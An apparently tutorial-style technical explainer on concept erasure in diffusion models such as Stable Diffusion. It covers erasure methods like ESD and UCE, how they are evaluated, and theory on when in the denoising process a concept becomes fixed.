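# Analysing the denoising process to check concept erasure in diffusion models

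## How diffusion models make images and how concepts are erased from them

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. In text-to-image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download, a user's prompt steers every step. Developers train these models on large numbers of images from the web, so the models also learn to draw things the developers don't want them to, such as nudity or a living artist's style. Concept erasure, which some researchers call concept unlearning, edits or steers a trained model so that it no longer generates a chosen concept.

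Another option is to filter the training data and retrain the model from scratch, but this takes a lot of compute and works less well than one might hope. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered images took 150,000 GPU-hours. On 4,703 test prompts, the older version 1.4 produced 796 images in which a detector found exposed body parts, and the retrained version still produced 417. The paper's erasure method needs only the name of the concept and a short run of further training, and it reduced version 1.4's count to 134.

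These counts are based on finished images. A diffusion model goes through dozens of intermediate states to produce each image, and an erasure edit may change some of them a lot and others hardly at all.

### The denoising process

Training starts from a clean image $x_0$ and spoils it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, an independent random value for every pixel. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, write the mixture at timestep $t$ as follows, except that they use $\alpha_t$ for the quantity that most other papers call $\bar\alpha_t$:

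$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

$\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises from 1 to $T$, which is commonly 1,000. At small $t$ the mixture is almost the clean image, and at $t=T$ it is almost pure noise. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and estimates the added noise. This estimate is called the noise prediction, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Training reduces the squared difference between the noise prediction and the true noise.

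Anyone who has the noisy state and an estimate of the noise can solve the mixing formula for the image. The result is the predicted clean image:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The predicted clean image is available at every step of generation, even the first, which makes it useful for inspecting an unfinished image. But the formula divides by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, which is tiny when the state is mostly noise. If $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.01, the image enters the mixture with weight 0.1 and the noise with weight 0.995, so any error in the noise prediction is about ten times larger in the predicted clean image. The prediction can also be blurry, because a network trained on squared error does best by predicting the average of all the images compatible with the noisy state, and averaging many different images blurs them.

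Generation runs from noise to image. Song and colleagues use the update

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + \sigma_t\,\epsilon'$$

Its first term moves towards the predicted clean image, its second adds back a smaller amount of the predicted noise, and its last adds fresh random noise $\epsilon'$ with strength $\sigma_t$. When $\sigma_t=0$, the process is deterministic, so the model, the prompt and the starting noise together determine the image. This is DDIM sampling, named after the paper *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*. One particular positive choice of $\sigma_t$ recovers the random sampler of *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), under which two runs from the same starting noise diverge.

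To check an erasure edit with deterministic sampling, a researcher can give the original and erased models the same starting noise and prompt, then attribute any difference between the two images to the edit. With random sampling, the comparison is fair only if both models also receive the same fresh noise at each step.

Song and colleagues showed that a sampler can use only a subset of the 1,000 timesteps, without retraining the network, and make good images 10 to 50 times faster. They also found that when sampling is deterministic, images made from the same starting noise share high-level features even if the number of steps differs. Papers on concept erasure commonly use 50 steps. The sequence of states from pure noise to the finished image is called the trajectory.

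### Early and late steps

The image is mostly noise in the early steps of generation and nearly clean in the late ones. The timestep number $t$ decreases during generation because higher values correspond to more noise added in training. For example, in a 50-step run over 1,000 timesteps, each step lowers $t$ by 20. After step 10, $t = 1000 - 10\times 20 = 800$ and the run is 10/50, or 20%, complete. In this run, "t=800", "step 10" and "20% complete" all refer to the same early point.

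| Steps completed | Timestep $t$ | Share of steps complete |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 10 | 800 | 20% |
| 25 | 500 | 50% |
| 40 | 200 | 80% |
| 50 | 0 | 100% |

Software packages shift these labels by a step or less, which seldom matters, but differences between authors can matter more. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) uses "t=5 or t=10 out of 50" for runs that have completed five or ten steps from pure noise, so its "t=10" is 800 in the table. On the thousand-step scale, "t=10" would mean an almost finished picture. The percentages also count steps and don't directly measure noise. The noise variance at any timestep is $1-\bar\alpha_t$ (*Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, 2021), and how quickly it falls depends on the developer's choice of schedule.

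### How the prompt steers each step

Stable Diffusion runs the diffusion process on compressed images instead of pixels, a design that Rombach and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). An encoder compresses the image into a smaller array of numbers, the latent $z$, and a decoder turns the final latent into an image. The formulas above still apply, with $z$ in place of $x$. The denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks its input in stages and then enlarges it again. To look at an unfinished image, researchers usually compute the predicted clean latent and pass it through the decoder.

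A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word, and the U-Net reads them through cross-attention layers. Each such layer computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the image features, one for each location. The layer multiplies the text's word vectors by a matrix $W_K$ to get the keys $K$ and by a matrix $W_V$ to get the values $V$. At each location, it compares the query with every word's key, uses a softmax to turn the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the words' values. Here $d$ is the length of a key. *TRACE* (2025), a paper on erasure, identifies $W_K$ and $W_V$ as the matrices that determine how concepts in the text influence the image.

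Much of the U-Net does not receive the prompt's words directly. In its self-attention layers, image locations attend only to one another. Gandikota and colleagues generated two similar car images from different prompts, only one of which contained the word "car", and mapped what each kind of layer contributed. Cross-attention's contribution depended on the word being in the prompt, while self-attention helped form the car in both images. A good part of what a model needs to draw a car is therefore in weights that never receive the word.

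The prompt's influence would still be rather weak without guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. They train a single network to work with and without a condition, by replacing the condition with an empty one at random during training. At each step of generation the sampler then runs the network twice and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\big]$$

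Here $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)$ is the prediction conditioned on the prompt $c$, and $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$ is the unconditional prediction. The scale $s$, which Ho and Salimans write as $1+w$, sets the strength of the guidance. At $s=1$ the formula returns the conditional prediction; Gandikota and colleagues used 7.5 when they measured image quality. The bracketed term is the direction in which the prompt shifts the image at that step. With exact predictions, it would match the gradient of a classifier that recognises $c$ in noisy images, up to a scale factor, but Ho and Salimans caution that the outputs of a real network need not be the gradient of any classifier.

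### What the erasure methods change

The method of Gandikota and colleagues, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, turns the guidance formula against the concept. They begin from a wish about probabilities: the edited model should generate an image $x$ with probability proportional to $P_{\theta^*}(x)/P_{\theta^*}(c|x)^{\eta}$, so that the more clearly the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, would recognise the concept $c$ in an image, the rarer the image becomes. Bayes' rule and the link between noise predictions and gradients of probability turn this wish into a target for the network. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which uses ESD as a baseline, writes the resulting loss in full:

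$$\mathcal{L}_{ESD}=\mathbb{E}_{z_t,c,t}\Big\|\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\Big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\eta\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\big]\Big)\Big\|_2^2$$

The first term is the edited model's prediction when the prompt names the concept, and it is the only term that training can change. Everything inside the large brackets comes from a frozen copy of the original model. The copy's unconditional prediction is the starting point, and the square brackets contain the direction toward the concept. The minus sign reverses that direction, and $\eta$ sets how far to move along it. The expectation is over timesteps, so the edit applies to both early and late steps.

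In each training round, the model being edited produces a partly denoised latent for the concept prompt. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that latent twice, with and without the prompt, and an optimiser adjusts the edited model's weights to move its own prediction closer to a target that combines the two. A thousand rounds with one latent each are enough, and the method needs no training images.

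Let $d$ be the concept's direction, and suppose that the edited model meets its target exactly and keeps its unconditional prediction. Guidance then subtracts $s\,\eta\,d$ from the unconditional prediction, whereas in the original model it added $s\,d$. At $s=7.5$ and $\eta=1$, guidance pushes the prediction away from a church by $7.5d$, the same amount by which it originally pushed towards one.

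Gandikota and colleagues offer two variants of ESD. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention weights, so its effect depends mostly on the words of the prompt. It suits artists' names. When the prompt named Van Gogh, it removed his style, and it left other artists' styles nearly untouched. ESD-u trains the other weights of the U-Net and has a global effect. When used to erase Van Gogh's style, it also removed traces of that style from pictures in other artists' styles. A global effect suits nudity, since many of the prompts that lead to nude images never mention it. Newer image generators based on flow matching predict a velocity instead of the noise, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of the ESD loss adapted to them.

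Closed-form edits skip training by gradient steps. UCE (Unified Concept Editing) replaces each key and value matrix in the cross-attention layers with the solution of a least-squares problem, which in outline is

$$\min_W\; a\sum_{e}\|We-W^{*}e'\|^2 + b\sum_{p}\|Wp-W^{*}p\|^2+\lambda\|W-W^{*}\|^2$$

where $W^*$ is the old matrix. The first sum asks that the text vector $e$ of each erased concept now produce what a harmless substitute $e'$ used to produce; the next asks that every concept $p$ on a list of things to keep produce what it always did; the last term holds the new matrix close to the old one. Because everything is a squared error in $W$, linear algebra gives the answer at once. RECE repeats such an edit several times. After each round it works out which text vector would still evoke the concept in the edited model, and then erases that one too. Both methods, with ESD, still served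 as baselines in October 2026, in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026).

Most methods replace the erased concept with one fixed target, such as a neutral word or the empty prompt. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) found that a fixed target harms other concepts unnecessarily, and that choosing a separate target for each erased concept preserves the others better.

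Other methods try to make the model less likely to generate images of the concept in general. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training objective on such images, so the model gets worse at predicting their noise. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model on the concept, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. Neither method depends on the prompt the way a cross-attention edit does, but both can easily damage neighbouring concepts.

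STEREO is one of several methods that use training to make an erasure harder to undo. After a first erasure, it searches for inputs that still bring the concept back and trains the model against them. This helps against inputs similar to those it found. Experiments are needed to determine whether it also helps against a different kind of test, such as one that starts from a half-finished image.

Finally, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) leaves the model's weights unchanged. At each sampling step, it adds a guidance term that points away from the unwanted concept. Negative prompts, which are widely used, have a similar effect. ESD can be understood as an attempt to build this steering into the weights, so that a user who downloads the model cannot simply switch it off.

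### Tests on finished images

Researchers mostly judge these methods by the images the edited models generate. For objects, Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase ten ImageNet classes one at a time, generated 500 images per class, and labelled them with a standard classifier, ResNet-50. On average, the share of images classified as the erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, though results varied widely between classes. The share fell from 99.6% to 0.4% for French horns, but only from 73.8% to 54.2% for churches, where the edit tended to remove the crosses and leave the building. As a side effect, recognition of the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%.

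A higher strength $\eta$ erases more of the target concept but does more damage to unrelated ones. With $\eta=1$, ESD-u removed 83% of nudity cases and lowered accuracy on unrelated objects by 7%. With $\eta=10$, it removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%.

No good classifier exists for artistic styles, so Gandikota and colleagues asked 13 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that an image came from the same artist as five real works. Genuine works scored 3.85, and the unedited model's imitations scored 3.21. After erasure with ESD-x, the imitations scored 1.12, compared with 2.00 for SLD and 2.22 for negative prompts.

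Almost every paper also includes a CLIP score and an FID. The CLIP score measures how well an image fits its prompt, using CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures the statistical difference between a set of generated images and a set of reference images, so lower is better. On ordinary captions, the original model had an FID of 14.50, and ESD-u with nudity erased had a slightly better 13.68. Gandikota and colleagues suspect that FID improved because the reference photographs contain no nudity either. The CLIP score barely changed, from 0.1592 to 0.1585. Both metrics are averages over ordinary captions, so we can learn very little from them about the erased concept.

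Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, list five later papers that adopted this way of testing and show how much it can miss. They wrote 5,056 prompts that combine everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials, so that a test of "car" would also cover "small red metallic car". CLIP detected the erased concepts and their variants in 92.7% of the unedited model's images and in 32.8% after ESD. RECE did best, at 23.1%. When they erased a broad class such as "vehicle", its members still appeared in more than 80% of cases across six categories. Whether this counts as a failure depends partly on what the concept includes, since someone who asks to erase "vehicle" may or may not mean every car. Testing only with the concept's name doesn't show whether its members still appear.

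More and better prompts would not close the gap entirely. SLD shows this most clearly, because it can produce clean images while leaving all of the original model's weights unchanged. A clean image therefore doesn't show that the model has lost anything. The test gives the same result whether the concept is blocked in how the model processes the word, in the guidance direction or in the weights that draw the shape, or is present in the image but missed by the detector.

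### Avoidance, removal and what a check can claim

Lu and colleagues turned this ambiguity into two hypotheses about what an erasure edit does. Under avoidance, the edit interferes with guidance, so the prompt steers the model toward something else, but the model can still generate the concept if it gets there another way. Under removal, the edit lowers the concept's unconditional likelihood (the probability that the model generates it without a prompt), possibly to zero, so the model may fail to generate the concept even if guidance is intact.

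The hypotheses predict different outcomes during denoising. If a model merely avoids churches, a half-finished image that already shows a church should often end up as a church. If the model has lost the ability to generate them, the remaining steps should turn the church into something else or spoil the image. An edit may have both effects, and their balance may differ between early and late steps.

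ESD shows why a method's name or stated aim does not establish whether it works by removal or avoidance. Its derivation starts from lowering the probability of all images of the concept, which sounds like removal, and Gandikota and colleagues described the result as permanent and impossible to circumvent even with access to the weights. But the loss constrains only the prediction for prompts that name the concept, and it reverses a direction computed from the frozen copy, which still represents the concept. That looks more like avoidance, at least for ESD-x. In ESD-u, the trained weights are also used for every other prompt, so more may change. Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, who both worked on ESD, also co-wrote the 2025 paper with Lu, which concludes that most existing methods rely on avoidance.

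What a check can establish also depends on the claim being tested, and people who say that a concept "is gone" may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that the concept doesn't appear under ordinary prompts. Classifier accuracy and detector counts test this directly, within the limits of the prompts and the detector. Sample size also matters, because even if 500 images from one prompt are all clean, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or one image in 170, at 95% confidence.

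A stronger claim is that nobody can recover the concept by a stated class of interventions, such as letting the erased model finish an image that the original model began, or adding extra noise along the trajectory. The claim has to state the class because a failed search is evidence only about that kind of search and the effort put into it. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, make this point about searches for prompts. They note that a low success rate shows that one method found nothing, and that a longer search may well find something.

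They therefore aim at a claim of another sort, that the probability of the concept is below a stated bound. To give it a definite meaning, they take the text vector of a prompt that names the concept, define a region of similar vectors around it, and fix a probability distribution over that region. The quantity of interest, $p^*$, is the chance that the concept appears when one draws a vector from this distribution and fresh noise for the sampler. Since nobody can compute $p^*$ exactly, they ask for an estimate $\hat{B}$ from a finite sample that satisfies

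$$\Pr\big(p^*\le \hat{B}+\varepsilon\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

with a small margin of error $\varepsilon$ (not the noise $\epsilon$ above) and a small risk $\delta$ that the bound fails. Such a bound holds for the chosen region and distribution and for no others. It also leaves room for rare exceptions: a model could have a leak probability of one in a million and still contain a single input that brings the concept back every time. Conversely, a model might resist every intervention on a list while nobody knows how often the concept turns up by chance.

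## What theory says about when a concept is decided

To choose and interpret tests that start from half-finished images, researchers need to know how early in generation an image's content becomes fixed. A half-finished image that already shows a church tests an erased model differently from one that could still become anything. One theoretical account treats generation as a choice between alternatives, made within a limited range of steps called the critical window. Another treats the network as a filter that restores coarse structure before fine detail. Both accounts can be derived from the mixing formula in a few lines.

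### A choice between two kinds of image

Suppose half the training images are churches, all very close to a point $m$, and half are barns, all very close to $-m$. This is a two-component Gaussian mixture with little spread within each component. The quantity $|m|^2$ sums squared values over the whole image, so it is large when churches and barns differ strongly or in many places.

After noising, each kind forms a Gaussian cloud with variance $1-\bar\alpha_t$ around $\pm\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,m$. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds that a noisy state $x_t$ belongs to a church:

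$$L=\log\frac{P(+m\mid x_t)}{P(-m\mid x_t)}=\frac{|x_t+\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,m|^2-|x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,m|^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}=\frac{2\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;m\cdot x_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

Let $r=\bar\alpha_t/(1-\bar\alpha_t)$ be the ratio of signal to noise. For a trajectory that ends as a church, $x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,m+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, and therefore

$$L=2r|m|^2+2\sqrt{r}\;m\cdot\epsilon$$

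The first term is the average log-odds. The second is random, with a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{r}\,|m|$. In the earliest steps $r$ is close to zero and so are both terms, which means that the state carries almost no information about the outcome. As the noise falls, the average grows in proportion to $r$ and the random part only with its square root, so the average eventually dominates. It reaches 1 when

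$$\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}=\frac{1}{2|m|^2}$$

This is a reasonable marker for the middle of the critical window, but not a sharp boundary. With an exact model and a random sampler, the kind that the log-odds favour at this point finally appears in 76% of runs. When $r$ is ten times smaller, the figure is 59%, only slightly better than chance, and when $r$ is ten times larger, it is 99%.

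| Separation | $\bar\alpha_t$ at 59% | $\bar\alpha_t$ at 76% | $\bar\alpha_t$ at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lvert m\rvert^2=50$ | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| $\lvert m\rvert^2=2$ | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Very different images therefore part ways early, while the state is still almost pure noise, and similar ones part later.

Suppose an edit makes churches a thousand times less likely relative to barns, but acts only from $\bar\alpha_t=0.2$ onwards. It subtracts $\ln 1000\approx 6.9$ from the log-odds. If $|m|^2=50$, the log-odds of a trajectory heading for a church already average 25 by then, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the edit reverses the odds in only about 0.5% of these trajectories. If $|m|^2=2$, the log-odds average 1, and the edit reverses nearly all of them.

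After the window, an edit can still change details that are undecided within a component, such as the colour of the church's walls. It can also change the outcome by removing the church component entirely. An ideal denoiser for a distribution containing only barns predicts a barn from any state, however church-like, so the remaining steps produce a barn. A real network is not guaranteed to do this from states unlike those it was trained on, and may produce a damaged picture instead.

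The window matters even with deterministic sampling, where the starting noise fixes the outcome, because it determines how large an edit must be to change that outcome. Early on, the state is typically within about one unit of the midpoint between the two kinds, measured along the line joining them. For $|m|^2=50$, it ends about seven units from that midpoint.

### Symmetry breaking in theory and in trained models

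Physicists call this kind of choice spontaneous symmetry breaking. A system with several equivalent outcomes ends up in one of them, as a ball does when the bottom of its bowl rises into a hump. In *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, Raya and Ambrogioni (2023) analysed a dataset of two points, at $+1$ and $-1$ on a line. They described the sampler's movement as motion in a potential, a landscape whose slope sets the direction of travel. At first the landscape has one valley, at zero, and random fluctuations die away. When $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ passes 0.64, or $\bar\alpha_t\approx0.41$, zero becomes a hump with a valley on each side, and fluctuations grow.

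The log-odds rule gives $\bar\alpha_t=0.33$ for the same two points. The two values differ because the log-odds rule concerns the evidence in the state, while the stability calculation concerns the stability of the sampler. For points at distance $|m|$ from zero, the stability calculation gives $\bar\alpha_t=\sqrt{1+|m|^4}-|m|^2$, which approaches $1/(2|m|^2)$ as $|m|$ grows. At $|m|^2=50$ both rules give 0.01. At $|m|^2=2$ the stability calculation gives 0.24 and the log-odds rule gives 0.20.

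Raya and Ambrogioni also proved that an instability occurs for any finite dataset whose points are centred on zero and have equal length, though they could calculate its exact time only in very simple cases. To look for it in models trained on small images from MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet, they skipped the first part of generation and fed the network fresh Gaussian noise at a later timestep. As they skipped more steps, FID hardly changed up to a threshold and then worsened sharply, which suggests that the steps before it contribute little.

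They tested this more directly by computing the potential along curves between pairs of generated images. A single valley split in two, as predicted, but significantly later than the threshold in the FID test. In a real model, several such splits evidently happen at different times, so a single "decision time" for a whole image would be misleading.

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, studied the $\pm m$ mixture in very high dimensions. They call the moment of choice speciation. In their potential, the hump appears at $\bar\alpha_t=1/(2|m|^2)$, the same value the log-odds rule gives for large separations. They also proposed a rule for real data with two distinct classes, $\Lambda\bar\alpha_t=1$, where $\Lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction in which the images differ most.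 For the mixture above, $\Lambda$ is about $|m|^2$, so this rule puts the choice at twice the $\bar\alpha_t$ at which the hump appears. They say the threshold of one is a convention and another number of similar size would do.

The researchers tested the rule by cloning unfinished images. A model generates an image up to some step, then the image is copied and the two copies continue with independent noise. If the copies end up in the same class only half the time, the class was still undecided when they separated. The researchers trained models on pairs of classes from several datasets and used a classifier to label the results. In every dataset, agreement between the copies rose from 50% to nearly 100% around the predicted time.

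| Dataset | Values per image | $\Lambda$ | Predicted $\bar\alpha_t=1/\Lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,024 | 7.66 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR | 3,072 | 16.72 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet, 16 × 16 | 768 | 3.05 | 0.33 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 12.11 | 0.08 |
| LSUN | 12,288 | 60.52 | 0.02 |

Both ImageNet rows use pandas and seashores, but the larger images contain four times as many values. For these images, $\Lambda$ is about four times as large and the predicted choice comes much earlier. The timing therefore depends on how the model represents an image as well as on the concept, so a result for small pixel images cannot be assumed to hold for the latents of Stable Diffusion.

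The theory of Biroli and colleagues assumes that the network has learned its training set exactly. Under this assumption, each trajectory commits to one particular training image at a second transition, later in generation. Models in practical use mostly avoid this transition because they learn a smoother approximation. If a model has memorised an image, though, the window for erasing that image may come much later than the window for erasing its class.

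Theorists are still extending these results and don't all define the transition in the same way. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) covers models that generate two linked kinds of data and finds that the link splits the transition into separate transitions at different times. It defines a transition as the point where one resting state of the sampler becomes several, whereas *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance* (2026) defines it by a change in the curvature of the log-probability. Anyone reporting a window therefore needs to state which definition they used.

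### Concepts within concepts

Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, proved bounds on when denoising fixes nested features of an image, such as whether it shows a building, whether the building is a church, and whether the church is Gothic or made of grey stone. They assume a perfect denoiser, continuous time, and data that are a mixture of many strongly log-concave components, which roughly means that each component has a single well-defined peak. Their thought experiment starts with images of brown cats, adds noise for a time $t$, and then denoises with the full model. If $t is small, the model returns brown cats, and if $t$ is large, it may return any image. In between, there may be a range of $t$ for which it returns only cats, but of every colour.

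Li and Chen define the lower end of this range as the time when noise has made brown cats and cats in general nearly indistinguishable. The upper end is the time when some cats begin to overlap with something that isn't a cat. For Gaussian components, the main terms are

$$T_{\text{lower}}\approx\ln(\text{largest distance from a brown cat to any cat}),\qquad T_{\text{upper}}\approx\ln(\text{smallest distance from a cat to a non-cat})$$

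In their notation, $\bar\alpha=e^{-2t}$. Ignoring constants, distances of 5 and 50 would put the range between $\bar\alpha=0.04$ and $\bar\alpha=0.0004$. Generation goes from high noise to low, so the model settles on a cat near the noisier end of this range and on its colour near the less noisy end. When clusters contain smaller clusters, a series of such results describes a sampler that settles one level at a time.

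The proof guarantees a clean range only if the concept's images lie closer to one another than to everything else. That is plausible for cats, but less so for nudity, which appears in photographs, paintings and sculpture. Li and Chen confirmed their bounds on synthetic data and ran what they call preliminary experiments on Stable Diffusion 2.1, using CLIP to label the features of the images. *Blink of an eye* (2025), which they later wrote with Karan, offers a theory of the same kind of localisation for generative models more broadly.

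Clusters of points are a crude model of images because images consist of parts. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart, 2024) instead uses data generated by a kind of grammar. A class label expands into a few high-level features, each feature expands into lower-level ones by rules chosen at random in advance, and the process repeats down to the visible data. The ideal denoiser for this grammar can be computed exactly.

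In the grammar, the class survives noise up to a sharp threshold and then becomes unrecoverable, provided the rules leave most combinations of features unused. Unused combinations let the denoiser correct a corrupted feature from its neighbours. One simulation has 32 symbols, each with eight possible rules, and each rule produces two symbols. In that simulation, the equation for the class implies that the class remains recoverable as long as the denoiser gives the correct visible symbols a probability above roughly 0.29. Low-level features instead fade smoothly as noise increases.

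Sclocchi and colleagues found the same pattern in a trained model. They added noise to 10,000 ImageNet photographs up to various timesteps, then denoised them with a diffusion model that receives no class labels. They compared each result with its original at different layers of an image classifier. Similarity in the last layer, which represents the class, dropped sharply around the middle of the thousand timesteps, while similarity in the early layers declined gradually. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) uses CLIP embeddings instead and places the class transition somewhat closer to pure noise, at 60% to 70% of the full noising time.

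Beyond the transition, the early layers were the most similar. The class had changed, but parts of the original image remained in the new one. A jaguar had the paws and ears of the dog in the original photograph, and a sofa's armrests had the shape of a car's headlights. Sclocchi and colleagues show that a two-component Gaussian mixture cannot reproduce this. Erasure might therefore remove a concept from a model but leave recognisable parts of it, or remove some of the parts but leave the concept.

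### Coarse structure before fine detail

The frequency account instead describes an image as a sum of waves, in which low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies carry edges and texture. In natural images, power falls steeply as frequency rises, so noise obscures the high frequencies first, as *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) notes.

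Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) apply this observation to erasure in *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process*. Their method, Key Step Concept Unlearning (KSCU), trains a model only on selected later steps. They assume that images form a stationary Gaussian random field, meaning that all pixels follow one joint Gaussian distribution whose statistics are the same everywhere in the image. Each frequency $\omega$ is then independent of the others and has an average power $S(\omega)$, which they assume always falls as frequency rises.

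The noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so the signal-to-noise ratio at frequency $\omega$ is $rS(\omega)$, with $r$ as before. The best estimate of the clean image rescales each frequency and multiplies it by the weight

$$H(\omega,t)=\frac{rS(\omega)}{1+rS(\omega)}$$

This is a Wiener filter, the standard tool for recovering a Gaussian signal from noise. A weight near zero suppresses a frequency and a weight near one restores it. If a frequency counts as having emerged when its weight reaches one half, it emerges at $r=1/S(\omega)$. For example, if a coarse wave has power 100 and a fine one has power 1, the coarse wave emerges at $\bar\alpha_t\approx0.01$, when the fine one has a weight of only about 0.01. The fine wave emerges at $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$. Coarse structure emerges before fine structure because $S(\omega)$ falls with frequency.

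Zhang and colleagues conclude that a concept's details are "mathematically inaccessible" in the early steps, and argue that training there can only damage the broad structures that are already forming. This assumes that the meaning of a concept lies in high frequencies, which the proof doesn't show. The proof puts frequencies in order but could hardly include concepts, because a Gaussian random field has a single peak, without separate peaks for churches and barns. Each weight rises smoothly, with no step that resembles a commitment to one concept.

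The mixture example gives a reason to doubt the premise for many concepts. Because the noise is equally strong at every frequency, the log-odds depend on $|m|^2$, the total power of the difference between two kinds of image, regardless of which frequencies carry that power. If churches and barns differ mainly in outline, the low frequencies can determine the building type before any fine detail has emerged.

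An experiment in the KSCU paper itself supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 50 steps with a prompt for a nude woman and switched to unconditional sampling partway through. The final image could be explicitly nude even when only the first five steps had used the prompt, and a nudity detector's score kept rising after the switch. The experiment used one prompt and doesn't show how often this happens, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that nudity is inaccessible during the first tenth of generation.

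The ImageNet results of Sclocchi and colleagues are also evidence against a simple match between meaning and scale, since low-level features sometimes outlasted the class. They are weaker evidence about frequency itself, because the early layers of a classifier also respond to colour, which can vary slowly across an image. The premise is most plausible for concepts that consist of texture, such as an artist's brushwork, and Zhang and colleagues do start training later for styles than for nudity. The frequency account establishes an order in which details appear, but where a given concept falls in that order has to be found out separately.

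### What theory predicts for an erasure edit

The KSCU paper explains its nudity result with a formula that fits the critical-window account better than the frequency one. For an ideal network, the unconditional noise prediction is an average of the predictions for all concepts, weighted by how probable each concept is given the current state:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)=\sum_{c'}p(c'\mid z_t)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c',t)$$

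Once a state makes nudity almost certain, nearly all the weight is on images with nudity, so the unconditional prediction continues to produce nudity without a prompt. Guidance also weakens, because the conditional and unconditional predictions become almost identical.

This leads to a prediction about ESD, the erasure method that trains a model to reverse the concept's direction. Let $p$ be the probability of a church in the two-component example. Given the prompt "church", the original model's predicted clean image is $m$. Without a prompt it is the average of the two kinds, $(2p-1)m$. If the edited model meets the ESD target exactly and its unconditional prediction stays unchanged, then its guided prediction is

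$$\hat{x}_0=\big[(2p-1)-2s\eta(1-p)\big]\,m$$

With $s=7.5$ and $\eta=1$, the prediction at $p=0.5$, when the choice is still open, is $-7.5m$, a strong push towards the barn. At $p=0.99$ it is $0.83m$, which is still on the church side. The prediction switches from barn to church when the odds on a church reach $1+2s\eta$, or 16 to 1. A trajectory slightly above these odds may still fall back, but one far above them should finish as a church despite the edit. The average trajectory passes 16 to 1 at $\bar\alpha_t\approx0.03$ when $|m|^2=50$ and at $\bar\alpha_t\approx0.41$ when $|m|^2=2$.

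In this idealised case, ESD makes the model avoid the concept but does not remove it. A trained model may behave differently. The edited model generates the unfinished images used in ESD's training, so fewer of them contain the concept as training proceeds. The loss therefore does little to constrain how the network handles an unfinished image that clearly shows a church.

These formulas don't give the step at which a real concept becomes fixed, because nobody knows $|m|$ for "church" in the latent space of Stable Diffusion. There may be no single value, since churches vary and the alternatives include far more than barns. The step also depends on how rare the concept is. Without a prompt, a concept that appears in one image in a thousand starts with log-odds of about $-6.9$, so the average trajectory needs roughly seven times the signal-to-noise ratio used above to reach even odds.

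Guidance works in the opposite direction. In the original model, at $p=0.5$ and $s=7.5$, the guided prediction is $7.5m$, far beyond any real church, and it moves the state towards the concept sooner than unguided sampling would. How much sooner depends on the guidance scale, the noise schedule and the network's errors, so researchers have to find the window by experiment for each concept.

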